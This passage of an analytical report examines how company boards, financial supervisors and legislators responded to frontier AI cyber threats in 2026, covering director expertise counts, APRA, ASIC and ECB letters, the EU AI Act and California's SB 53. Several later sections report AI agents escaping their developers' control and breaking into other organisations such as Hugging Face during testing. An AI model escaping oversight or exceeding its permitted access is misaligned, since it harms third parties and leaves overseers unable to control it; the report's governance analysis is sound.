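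The Conference Board attributes the European increase partly to new EU law, including the AI Act, whose fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. But it finds that US companies are reaching similar levels of disclosure without comparable federal rules. The new law therefore probably had more effect on which AI risks European companies described than on whether they mentioned AI.

### Whether 3% or 20% of directors know about AI

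The April 2026 release also reported that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed AI expertise, up from 1.5% in 2021. Four months later, Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) said that 68% of S&P 500 companies had at least one non-executive director with AI skills. The bank used June 2026 data from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote at company meetings.

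These two figures are closer than they look, because one is a share of directors and the other a share of boards. If every board had ten non-executive directors and the 2.7% who are AI experts were spread among them at random, 76% of boards (0.973¹⁰) would have no AI expert and 24% would have at least one.

The comparable ISS figure is almost 700 directors, or about a fifth of the total, which is still about seven times the Conference Board's 2.7%. That puts the total at about 3,500 non-executive directors, and 2.7% of them would be about 95. ISS therefore credits at least 600 people with AI skills whom the Conference Board does not count.

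The Conference Board counts the skills that companies list for their directors. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition* (2024), directors typically choose their own skills from a list supplied by the company, which often limits the number disclosed to three or four. A director who knows something about AI may therefore list finance, strategy and technology instead. The following year's edition, The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025), calls this self-reporting "a major caveat".

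Morgan Stanley's article does not give ISS's criteria for AI skills, but its results suggest they are generous. Of the directors counted as having AI skills, 62% joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, compared with 63% of directors in general. If most of them were specialists companies had recruited after ChatGPT appeared, they would be newer to their boards than other directors.

Niemann's study of Fortune 100 filings shows that companies use the term AI experience loosely. The experience they described ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Most companies that added AI to a director's biography did so for someone already on the board.

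For example, a hypothetical retailer appoints a former software executive to its board in 2019 and lists her skills as technology, finance and strategy. In 2026 it adds a sentence to her biography about the machine-learning products her old team sold. A count of listed skills still records her as a technology expert, but a search of biographies for AI experience now identifies her as an AI-skilled director, even though she knows no more about AI than she did before.

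Directors like her could account for the whole difference. The Conference Board finds that 51% of S&P 500 directors have technology expertise. If a third of them also listed some AI experience in their biographies, they would add 17 percentage points to the 2.7%, for a total of about 20%.

Timing may explain part of the difference. The Conference Board's data stop in December 2025, whereas ISS could use the proxy statements that companies published in spring 2026. Biographies can change a lot in one season. The share of Fortune 100 companies that mentioned AI in directors' qualifications rose from 26% in 2024 to 44% in 2025. New appointments explain little of the difference, because on ISS's figures, directors with AI skills who joined by 2022 make up about 12% of all non-executive directors, more than four times the Conference Board's total.

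The Conference Board's figure is probably closer to the number of directors who could build an AI system or run a company that builds one, while ISS's is closer to the number with any relevant background. Neither organisation tested what the directors knew. In the Conference Board's survey, only 23% of executives called their board highly fluent in AI.

Computer security knowledge may be more useful than AI knowledge against agentic attacks, since many attacks still exploit outdated software and stolen passwords. It is also far more common among directors. The Conference Board finds cybersecurity expertise among 27% of S&P 500 directors, and ISS finds that 80% of S&P 500 companies have at least three non-executive directors with information security skills.

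ISS counts fewer AI-skilled directors at smaller companies. Its *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers 3,048 US companies, mostly outside the S&P 500, and finds that 16% have at least one director with specialised AI skills. ISS warns that many of the boards with such skills depend on a single person, who may leave.

Appointing more specialists to boards would not necessarily help. *Enhancing AI Governance* (Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood) cautions that reserving board seats for specialists has drawbacks. A director still has to vote on pay, acquisitions and everything else. Only 21% of the executives in the Conference Board's survey said their company planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise, while 26% said theirs would concentrate on training. Boards may also have become more conservative in recruiting. The Conference Board's *Fewer Fresh Faces are Entering Corporate Boardrooms*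 (2026) reports that a shrinking share of new directors are serving on a board for the first time.

### Which committee is responsible

Niemann found that about 40% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed in 2025 that a board committee was responsible for overseeing AI, compared with 11% a year earlier. Companies usually chose the audit committee, which also oversees cybersecurity at 78% of them. Having the same directors oversee both makes sense for agentic threats, which involve both, but it adds work to a committee that already supervises the accounts.

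Disclosures were more detailed when a technology or governance committee oversaw AI. Those committees were also more likely to have this responsibility written into their charters, which set out their duties. A company that names its audit committee may have thought hard about AI, or may simply have assigned it to the committee that handles other risks.

The audit committee is the one most likely to oversee AI, but Morgan Stanley reports that only 46% of directors with AI skills sit on one, while 42% sit on pay committees and 39% on nominating committees. Directors with security skills are more likely to sit on audit committees, so an audit committee may be better equipped to ask about the company's defences than about its AI agents.

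Only 8% of the 3,048 companies that ISS studied disclosed any board oversight of AI, and 9% acknowledged having an AI policy. The companies in the study are much smaller on average than those in the Fortune 100, which probably explains most of the difference from Niemann's 40%.

The 8% can also give a false impression of decline. An earlier study of S&P 500 proxy statements, ISS-Corporate (2024), found board oversight of AI at about 15% of companies, but it counted any company that disclosed at least one director with AI expertise. The 2026 study must have used a narrower definition, because it found AI-skilled directors at twice as many companies as had oversight. By the older definition, at least 68% of the S&P 500 would now count as having oversight.

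ISS concludes that AI use at most of these companies takes place in a "policy vacuum". Its evidence doesn't support that, because companies can have policies they don't publish. Companies face legal pressure to disclose risks, but disclosures about AI oversight are mostly voluntary, so filings probably exaggerate companies' concern about AI and omit some of what they do to manage its risks.

According to Niemann, 58% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed in filings in 2025 that they prepared for cyberattacks with simulations or similar exercises, up from 3% in 2019. These disclosures come closer to measuring tested readiness than counts of risk factors do, but the figures don't show how long the companies took to recover or whether any of the simulated attackers used AI.

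### What a filing can date

A risk factor in a company filing shows that somebody at the company knew about the risk by the filing date. The directors may have discussed it a year earlier or not at all. The Conference Board counted companies whose filings disclosed AI as a material risk. Business Chief (2026) reported the result as 83% of S&P 500 boards having "formally named AI a material risk", but the count does not show that any board had voted on it.

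Annual reports are also too infrequent to follow a fast-growing threat. By the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, most large companies had already filed for the year, and their next 10-K was due about 11 months later. Companies must update their risk factors in quarterly reports when a risk changes materially, so some may have reacted sooner, but these studies counted annual reports.

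The most recent risk-factor count stops in December 2025, so none of the counts can show how companies responded to Mythos Preview or to the breach at Hugging Face. Only the ISS data from June 2026 are recent enough to reflect any reaction to Mythos, and they describe directors' skills.

Filings are also weak evidence that companies acknowledge AI risk before public authorities act, because many of the risks they list are regulations. In the Conference Board's 2025 count, 41 companies cited changing rules on AI, and many named the EU's AI Act. A company that warns investors about the Act's fines is counted as disclosing AI risk, even though it is responding to a law that had already passed.

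## How financial supervisors responded in 2026

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, financial authorities responded with public letters and statements. Most of these have exact dates, so their reactions are easier to follow than those of companies.

### Nine responses in five months

The table counts days from Anthropic's announcement. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Date | Days | Authority | Addressed to | Instrument | Legal force |
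|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Up to 23 | US officials | Banks | Meetings | No new duty |
| 30 April | 23 | APRA (Australia) | Every firm it supervises | Letter | Guidance on binding standards |
| 8 May | 31 | ASIC (Australia) | Financial services licensees, market participants and their directors | Open letter | Guidance on existing duties |
| 15 May | 38 | Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England and Treasury (UK) | Regulated firms | Joint statement | Guidance on existing rules |
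| 21 May | 44 | New York's financial regulator | Firms it regulates | – | – |
| June | 55–84 | Five Eyes security agencies | Companies and their leaders | Joint statement | None |
| 7 July | 91 | European Central Bank (ECB) | Chief executives of the large banks it supervises | Letter with a deadline | Request based on binding EU rules |
| 7 July | 91 | European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) | – | Formal warning | None |
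| 31 August | 146 | Financial Stability Board | – | – | None over firms |

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors risks to the EU's financial system, and the Financial Stability Board coordinates national authorities worldwide, but neither can give orders to banks. None of the responses whose legal force is clear created a new binding rule. Supervisors in Australia, Britain and the euro area gave much the same advice, which was to install security updates faster, expose fewer systems to the internet, check suppliers and prepare to recover from an attack.

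Some security agencies responded before the supervisors did. In its letter of 30 April, APRA referred firms to advice on frontier models that the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, had already published.

The ESRB probably adopted its warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences* dates the warning to 25 June, and the warning's file name contains the same date. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote on 7 July that the ESRB had published it that day.

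According to Central Banking, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warned that the time available to respond to an attack had shrunk from days to minutes. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* reports that the ESRB also called frontier models a source of systemic risk, meaning a risk to the whole financial system. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, said in a report that a single weakness can become systemic when many banks depend on the same supplier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026).

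### What APRA found inside large firms

APRA's letter comes closest to an examination of boards among these responses, because it draws on the regulator's late-2025 review of selected large banks, insurers and pension funds. APRA did not say how many firms it reviewed or name them. It chose them deliberately, so they may not be typical of Australian finance. All of them were adopting AI, and APRA offered its findings as lessons for firms that had started later.

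Boards were keen on what AI could do for productivity and customer service. But those that relied on vendors' summaries had not looked closely enough at how unpredictably a model can behave, or how a failure would affect critical operations. Vendors are a poor source on either question because they have a product to sell and may not know which of a bank's systems would stop working if the product failed.

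APRA's harshest phrase comes from the part of its letter written for executives. There, APRA found that firms' governance, risk management, assurance (checking that controls work) and operations were "failing to keep pace" with their adoption of AI. This finding did not compare boards with regulators.

Several of the detailed findings bear on agentic threats:

- **Software updates.** Firms' timetables for fixing weaknesses did not consistently match the speed of AI-assisted attackers. Firms were also using AI to find more weaknesses, which gave them more to fix.
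- **Access.** The systems that control who can log in to what had not yet adjusted to AI agents. If an agent works through an employee's account, the firm may be unable to tell which of the two did something.
- **Unapproved tools.** Some staff used AI outside approved controls. Many firms relied on policies against this, or on detecting it afterwards, when they could have blocked it.
- **Audit.** Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess AI, particularly AI agents. Their boards therefore had little independent evidence to set against a vendor's presentation.
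- **Suppliers.** Few firms had robust contingency plans for losing a critical AI supplier, or had tested how they would replace one.

The finding about suppliers is rare evidence on whether firms have tested their readiness. However, APRA wrote "many" and "few" without giving numbers, so readers cannot work out what share of boards fell short or check later whether that share has dropped.

The 23 days in the table make APRA look faster than it was. It did the examination before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and only one paragraph of its letter covered cyber threats from such models. If "late 2025" means October to December, the findings were four to seven months old when APRA published them. At a doubling time of four months, AI capability would have grown by a factor of 2 to 3.4 in the meantime. On the other hand, APRA was asking boards about AI months before the Mythos announcement.

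APRA's letter on AI was the first time it had published expectations of boards specific to AI, according to Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) in *APRA's AI letter*. APRA expected directors to understand AI well enough to challenge management, and to oversee a strategy with defined triggers for stepping in when a system does not work as intended. Directors can't easily meet that expectation by listening to a vendor, because the triggers depend on how much disruption their own firm can tolerate.

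### ASIC's letter and the roundtables

ASIC, the markets regulator, addressed directors directly in its *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026), eight days after APRA wrote. Commissioner Simone Constant told them not to wait for "perfect clarity" about the new models. She said boards should be able to produce the evidence behind their confidence, such as test results, audit findings and independent checks, rather than rely only on assurances. APRA had criticised boards for trusting vendors too readily, and ASIC's advice applied equally to assurances from their own managers.

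ASIC ended its letter by asking firms to table and discuss it at their boards and risk committees. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) treated this as compulsory in *Government bodies and regulators sound warnings on developments in Artificial Intelligence*. ASIC had written "please" and did not ask firms to confirm that the discussion had taken place, but a firm that needs an ASIC licence has good reason to comply.

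A board that meets quarterly would have discussed the letter by 21 August, with a maximum wait of 15 weeks. Every such board would then have had a dated discussion of frontier AI, although one discussion might not lead to a decision, let alone a rehearsal.

In June and July, APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. The organisations included banks, insurers, mortgage brokers and some technology suppliers that neither authority regulates. APRA and ASIC published the results on 27 August, 142 days after the Mythos announcement.

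The participants reported that boards had become more engaged with frontier AI. APRA and ASIC wrote that Anthropic's post about Mythos had been a "crystallising moment" for many. They also said that slow or unclear decisions could be as disruptive as technical weaknesses. In a fast attack there might be no time to ask the board whether to shut down a payment system, so directors needed to decide in advance who could do it and which services to restore first.

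The August paper turned this into questions for boards, including whether directors have already made their main decisions about shutdown, recovery and communications, and whether anyone has tested those decisions under pressure. The regulators consider it a priority gap if directors would be debating them for the first time during an incident. They also suggest looking for evidence that frontier AI has changed a firm's governance, risk appetite or investment, which is a stricter test than whether AI is on the agenda.

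The regulators talked with firms at the roundtables but did not inspect the firms' defences there. People may be reluctant to admit ignorance in front of their regulator, and the least interested firms were probably absent. The paper may therefore be too generous to boards when it says that the question is no longer whether firms understand the risk. Less than a year earlier, APRA had found that boards were still learning about AI. Alongside the paper, ASIC called on boards to "move beyond awareness", so the regulators did not think that firms were ready.

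### The European deadline and what followed

The ECB was slower to write to banks but asked more of them. On 13 May, Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, urged euro-area banks to prepare quickly for attacks using Mythos or similar tools (Free Malaysia Today, *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks*, 2026). The formal letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), followed eight weeks later.

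Buch told each bank to assess the threat without delay and submit an action plan by 31 October. The plan had to name measures, resources, responsible people and dates. In the short term, banks were to focus on protecting systems exposed to the internet, installing many more updates, watching their networks more closely and checking suppliers. Longer-term work included replacing old technology and rehearsing attacks that move quickly or exploit unknown weaknesses.

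Buch addressed chief executives but placed the main responsibility on banks' management bodies, the EU legal term for the people who run and oversee a bank, including its board. Pape notes in *ECB tells banks* that the deadline also applied to the euro-area subsidiaries of the US banks J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

Banks had 116 days to write their plans. If AI capability doubles every four months, it would nearly double in that time. However, Buch asked for the most urgent work to start immediately, and banks could install updates before finishing their plans.

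The banks sent in their replies, according to the Greek business site newmoney. The plans go only to supervisors, so outsiders can't tell how good they are. Buch promised to compare the plans and share the conclusions with banks.

On 19 November, the ECB published the results of its annual review of 108 large banks. It found deficiencies in cyber security, supplier management or other technology controls at 92% of them (Bentzien 2026, *EZB*). Nearly three-quarters of lenders received poor supervisory scores (Walker 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*).

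Those results came 19 days after the deadline for the action plans, so they are unlikely to be an assessment of the plans. A bank with one modest weakness may also count towards the 92%. Even so, attentive supervision had not been enough to make these banks ready. The ECB had examined them and run a cyber stress test on them in 2024, and in July 2026 it was still telling them to fix problems from earlier inspections.

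The ECB imposed new measures on 78 banks to correct problems. Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026) reports that only 12% of the measures concerned operational risk, the category that normally includes technology failures, compared with 33% for credit risk. There were about half as many new measures as the year before. However, the ECB had deliberately simplified its review to focus on the most severe problems, and measures from earlier years could still apply, so the number of new measures is a poor guide to how hard the ECB is pressing banks on cyber security.

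For 2027 to 2029, the ECB plans inspections of cyber security and suppliers, a study of AI-driven threats, and penetration tests, in which testers attack a bank's systems as a real intruder would. It says it will take enforcement action if the most serious weaknesses persist, according to trend's *EZB*.

AFME, which lobbies for banks in Europe, asked the ECB to delay inspections and penetration tests and cancel a yearly questionnaire on technology risk. It argued that these took up the time of the specialists who had to repair systems. The ECB moved the questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and agreed to consider other changes case by case.

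AFME had a point about the questionnaire, since filling in a form does not fix anything. Its argument is weaker for penetration tests, which take up specialists' time but are also among the few ways to learn whether a bank's defences work.

### Whether regulators acted before boards

The first five authorities in the table had responded before the US directors' association opened its June survey, in which a record share of directors had cyber threats on their agendas. APRA wrote on day 23 and New York's regulator had responded by day 44, while the survey opened on day 70. These dates would contradict the common claim that boards responded before regulators if the survey showed when boards first reacted, but it does not.

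The association's survey runs once a quarter, so it doesn't show that regulators acted before boards. If one board held an emergency meeting on 10 April and another first discussed Mythos in June, both could give the same answer, and the survey would date both discussions to the second half of June. A regulator's public letter has an exact date, but most board discussions leave no public trace, so regulators will usually appear to have acted first.

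Even serious attacks can stay private for a while. Newmoney reports that a Cypriot bank suffered a 200-hour attack in the third quarter of 2026, and that the public learned of it only after the quarter ended. The bank's directors and supervisor may have known much sooner.

The survey covered directors of US public companies in every industry, and most of those companies receive no letters from APRA or the Bank of England. So comparing Australian letters with American boards can't establish whether supervisors or boards led.

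There is some direct evidence that firms were acting before their supervisors wrote to them. In its April letter, APRA said it had already heard "clear recognition" from firms that they needed a step change in cyber security. By 13 May, large US banks with early access to Mythos were hurrying to fix dozens of weaknesses that the model had found, according to Free Malaysia Today. Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, through which authorities and financial firms work together, had scheduled a webinar on frontier AI for 14 May, the day before the UK joint statement.

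None of this evidence shows what directors did. Security staff could have recognised the threat, and executives could have ordered the repairs, before the board discussed either. US officials also met banks in April, so the banks may have acted quickly partly because of those meetings.

The best clue to what prompted boards to act comes from the roundtable participants, who credited Anthropic's post. They did so at meetings run by APRA and ASIC, although crediting the regulators' letters would have flattered their hosts more. Most plausibly, Anthropic's post prompted boards and regulators to act at about the same time. The letters may then have reached boards that had missed the news or decided it could wait.

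That second group may be large. Few banks had made much progress on their own against another threat, the possibility that future quantum computers will break today's encryption. The Greek site myportal cites a European Banking Authority survey of 85 EU banks in which only 8%, or about seven, had a working plan to replace vulnerable encryption. The international target date was 2035, so waiting was less reckless than it would be with AI-assisted attacks. Still, banks that put off this upgrade until a supervisor asks about it could also put off more urgent ones.

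Supervisors could settle the question for the firms they supervise. APRA, for example, could ask each firm when its board first discussed Mythos, when the board approved any money or new limits, and when the firm held its first rehearsal. The first two dates should be in the board minutes. If most boards first discussed Mythos before 30 April, APRA's letter did not prompt those discussions, though it might still have brought decisions forward.

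### Letters that added no duty

A sceptic could say that these authorities responded quickly only because their task was easy. Writing a letter takes far less work than rebuilding a bank's computer systems, and most of the advice was old. The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury noted that their UK statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations", and ASIC said much the same of its letter.

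A sceptic could also question how urgent the threat was. The ECB found in its financial stability report that malicious acts caused a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and that most had little impact. Income Magazine's *BCE* reports that about a third of cyber incidents came from outside suppliers. On those figures, a bank worried about outages should give its suppliers' technical faults more attention than hackers.

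The figures are less reassuring about rare but severe attacks, because they cover less than six months after the Mythos announcement and one successful attack on a shared supplier could do more damage than many small incidents. Other figures show an increase. Christodoulos Patsalides, governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus, counts about 800 publicly disclosed attacks worldwide in 2025 that had a political dimension or targeted critical infrastructure, twice as many as in 2022, according to Cyprus Mail. Part of that increase may be because victims have become more willing to disclose attacks. The authorities' advice is useful even if they have overestimated the role of AI, because tested backups and recovery plans help whether a system fails because of an attacker or a supplier's mistake.

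Supervisors can enforce the rules behind their guidance. Buch relied on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law adopted in December 2022 that already requires banks to manage technology risks. The UK authorities likewise cited their operational resilience rules. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) interprets the UK statement as a signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply those rules to frontier AI.

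Such a signal has practical consequences because the existing rules are general. If a rule requires banks to install security updates within a reasonable time, a bank that took 30 days might have defended that as normal practice before April 2026. That defence is harder to make once the bank's supervisor has written that AI lets attackers exploit weaknesses much faster, even though the wording of the rule has not changed.

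In Australia, ASIC had recently taken FIIG Securities, an investment firm, to court over weak cyber security, and the firm had to pay A$2.5 million. Ashurst describes this as the first civil penalty for inadequate cyber security under the general duties of a financial services licence. ASIC cited the judgment in its May letter, which told directors that cyber risk management must be "demonstrably effective" and proportionate to the business. A large bank could easily afford a fine of that size, but the judgment makes later threats more credible.

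The authorities had not yet taken any enforcement action over frontier AI in these letters. APRA had only threatened it, and the ECB reserved it for serious weaknesses that banks fail to fix. Financial supervisors were quick to issue warnings and guidance, but their binding rules were older than the threat, as we would expect from Bennett Moses's view of technology law. Those rules had not made firms ready by the time Mythos appeared, judging by APRA's findings in late 2025 and the ECB's long list of open problems.

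### Companies without such a supervisor

Finance is unusual because a supervisor can demand a bank's plan, send inspectors to check it and penalise the bank if it does not carry it out. No authority examines most manufacturers and retailers in this way. The Five Eyes agencies and Britain's technology minister sent these companies similar warnings, which their directors could ignore.

The EU's NIS2 directive sets security duties for sectors such as energy, transport and health, and Buch referred banks to national initiatives based on it. However, these duties do not guarantee regular examinations. The ECB intends to compare banks' recovery plans with one another, but a hospital may be legally required to manage cyber risk without anyone comparing its plan with those of a hundred other hospitals.

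APRA and the ECB already had the powers they needed to respond quickly in 2026, so their responses don't show that regulators in general can act as fast. Outside supervised sectors, a company's board may well be the first body able to make it act.

Even financial supervisors have little power over AI developers. In May, euro-area banks had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model, while some of their American competitors were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems. The ECB could urge its banks to hurry, but it could not order Anthropic to give them access.

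By December the European Banking Authority was reporting that banks used frontier models to look for flaws in their systems, so access had improved for at least some of them. Many had to get access through large suppliers. The ECB noted in its stability report that these suppliers often have privileged access to the most capable models and the expertise to use them, but most are based outside the EU. A bank that hires one may defend itself better but become more dependent on a company its supervisor has little power over. The ECB also wanted banks to advise customers to keep enough cash in case their bank's systems went down.

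## How long binding rules on AI developers have taken

Financial supervisors have little power over AI developers, so authority over those companies has to come from legislators or from general laws that apply to every business. The claim that regulators respond last should be easiest to support here, because new legislation is the slowest kind of response.

A law can be delayed at several steps. The table gives the month of each step, with the number of months since the proposal in brackets.

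| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Duties apply | Power to punish | First use of powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 (38) | August 2025 (51) | August 2026 (63) | Information requests, August 2026 (64) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 (38) | December 2027 (79) and August 2028 (87) | With the duties | Not yet due |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 (8) | – | – | – |
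| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 (9) | January 2026 (12) | January 2026 (12) | No known penalty |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 (9) | January 2027 (22) | January 2027 (22) | Not yet due |
| US FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Pending | – | – | – |

The EU took 63 months to put duties on frontier developers. California did it in a quarter of that time, so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the EU's pace.

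### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal classified AI by its use. It treated software that ranked job applicants as high-risk, but not spam filters, and had no obvious place for a model that could do both jobs. EU governments added general-purpose AI to their draft in December 2022, and the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" to its draft in June 2023.

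The rules for these models took 12 months from the Parliament's draft to be adopted, 26 to apply and 38 to become enforceable, which was 44 months after the release of ChatGPT. The 38 and 44 months are better estimates of the EU's response lag for frontier AI than the 63 months from the original proposal, which include two years of work on other kinds of AI.

Legislators built part of the delay into the law. Developers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish them until a year later, and they have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer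 with sales of €40 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them that July. They will now apply to uses such as recruitment from December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028. The Commission argued mainly that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. These duties have little to do with whether a developer can contain its own agents.

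The EU can also legislate quickly, as it did in the same package when it banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. That was within 11 months of a scandal in January over such images made with xAI's Grok model. The ban was narrow and almost nobody defends the practice, whereas rules on testing frontier models are broader and have powerful opponents.

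### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked developers about safety, security and the monitoring of released models, and the other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says more than 30 companies replied about safety and security, which seems to merge the two sets and overstates the size of the safety inquiry.

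Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in early December, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". The Commission had therefore begun to use its powers but had not yet punished a developer for a breach.

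The Act may not cover what happened. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers contest its reach. The Act exempts some research, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, using at least one model that the company had not released. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could be treated as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would get around the exemption. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If she is right, the power to punish took effect about three weeks after the breach. The EU spent years on the law, but it does not cover the best-documented case of runaway agents if the exemption applies.

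### California's veto and second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill covering models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers would have had duties to meet before training began. Most of these duties would have applied from January 2025, with yearly outside audits from January 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The 2026 attack on the European Commission, which reportedly involved an open-source tool, gives his objection some support, though danger from smaller models doesn't mean the largest ones are safe.

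Newsom then convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 was an attempt to turn that advice into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety law.

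SB 53 passed in nine months partly because legislators had already debated many of the issues over SB 1047. Counting from the earlier bill, California took 23 months to put duties on frontier developers. The second bill was also weaker. A California State Assembly analysis lists the concessions, which include cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and counting some kinds of incident only if they cause harm.

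### What developers have to do

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and keep unreleased models secure. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These risks include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. As far as the public knows, the damage at Hugging Face was far below those thresholds.

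Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face breach would not qualify as a loss of control. It might qualify under the category for models that deceive their developer to get around controls, but that category has its own conditions. A duty to report every escape within 15 days would be more useful for agentic threats. Developers took months to disclose several of the 2026 incidents, and this duty could have alerted officials sooner if the developers had noticed the escapes.

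New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The regulator already examines banks, so it has experience with the kind of close supervision that AI developers have not yet faced. The EU requires developers of the riskiest models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect the models from hackers. Developers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, and must do so immediately, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

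SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Two other California laws from 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the people who check AI systems. As debated in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Illinois' SB 315 requires audits, but only from 2028, at least 17 months after the Hugging Face breach.

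These laws give directors only a small role. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for safety concerns and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives boards a source of information not wholly dependent on senior management. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only two weeks after its monitoring tool raised an alarm, so a quarterly summary could easily have come too late, and it would have covered the problem only if an employee had reported it. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires directors to approve a dangerous test before it starts.

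### The first lawsuit

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group said OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its newest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already looking into the Hugging Face breach, and he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month.

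Bonta sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The nuisance provision dates from 1872. SB 53 might still figure in the case, since an unfair competition claim can rest on the violation of another statute. Even so, the first major state case over runaway agents relies largely on law much older than AI, as Bennett Moses's account of law and technology would suggest.

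The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

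The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. The court could find many more violations if it counted misleading statements separately. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than a penalty of either size.

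No court has ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson says in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. That objection is fair as a point about consistency, because Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

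The case also shows how hard it is for officials to get information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If this is true, he still did not have the information he wanted after six weeks, even though he knew exactly what to ask for and had the legal power to demand it.

### Washington and London

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". Each company is to have an outside auditor and a board committee for these controls. The accord therefore places more demands on directors than SB 53 or the AI Act, and it came only 70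 days after OpenAI's admission, but it is voluntary and not legally binding.

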